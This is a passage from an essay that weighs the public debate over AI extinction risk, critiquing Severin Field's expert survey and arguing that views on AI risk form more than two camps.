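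In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) scores both men's essays in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, Pinker calls Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points" and is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander answers that people will hand over control themselves. The piece is satire and no substitute for the essays, but Robbins makes the serious point that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants to ban it. Their position is far from Andreessen's view that any slowing of AI causes deaths.

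Pinker and Alexander each answered the other's arguments in writing, at length and within weeks, so neither is guilty of dialogic irrationality. Pinker has continued the argument in a friendlier setting, the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), released on 27 November. On the charge of dishonor, Alexander has a point about the attacks on people's lives and motives, if Pinker spread them as Alexander says. But that has nothing to do with e/acc, Mitchell or Narayanan.

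### What Field's survey can show

These people are all famous and may not be typical. Severin Field surveyed 111 less prominent experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. About one in ten responded, and about two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

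| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
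| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Only 17 percent agreed with the last statement. It is the closest to e/acc's outlook, although Jezos and bayeslord also said they supported alignment research.

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas. Russell's coffee robot illustrates one of them, instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

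The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Field also reports that 15 percent of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people, so 15 percent is about four of them. It probably included most of the sample's eight or so safety researchers, almost none of whom agreed. If it included all of them, about 24 percent of the other 17 people would have agreed, which narrows the gap considerably.

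The survey also can't show whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry, since people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field's experiment comes closer to testing this. He gave each participant a short reading chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news story that didn't mention extinction, and then repeated his questions. The warnings made no clear difference. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, but the result hardly suggests that explaining the argument to skeptics would persuade them.

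Above all, his explanation doesn't fit the people in this section. LeCun argued with Russell about instrumental convergence six years before the survey appeared, and Belrose and Pope have written long essays on closely related arguments, so they know the case for worrying and reject it. We also can't infer from the survey what AI researchers in general think, because nine in ten of those he wrote to didn't answer, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, which Alexander cites, is better for that.

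### More than two camps

Field thinks his respondents hold one of two worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, but his own figures suggest the split is less clean. In his survey, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both, assuming everyone answered both questions. The two views are compatible, just as a doctor can think the newspapers exaggerate an epidemic and still want her colleagues to prepare for it.

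Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, make a similar complaint about the supposed conflict between "Ethics", people who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and "Alignment", people who fear losing control of future systems. The two groups clashed in March 2023 over the open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, which some researchers thought distracted from present harms. This division differs from the one between risk proponents and technical skeptics, since someone in either Ethics or Alignment could be skeptical about extinction.

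Bristow and colleagues list nine questions on which people disagree, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether open models are a significant danger. If each question had only a yes or no answer, there would be 512 possible sets of answers. Many would be rare, since people's answers to different questions tend to be correlated, but the rest would still be too varied to describe as two camps. They also warn that sorting people into camps makes conflict worse, partly because it leaves fewer people whom both sides will listen to. Narayanan and Kapoor could be among those people, and a critic who calls them accelerationists makes that harder.

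The skeptics in this section are better evidence that people's answers are scattered than a list of questions is. LeCun thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, while Belrose and Pope are reassured by how well the training methods for those models work. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the slowness of institutions, which would matter even if the technology advanced quickly. Pinker doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, and Mitchell mainly questions whether machines understand what they seem to.

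A reader can't simply add these arguments together, because some undercut others. If LeCun is right that dangerous future systems will work quite differently from language models, Belrose and Pope's evidence about controlling today's models will be less reassuring. But these researchers don't share each other's reasons, let alone Verdon's thermodynamics, so their agreement that a catastrophe is unlikely is better evidence than the same number of e/acc accounts repeating a slogan.
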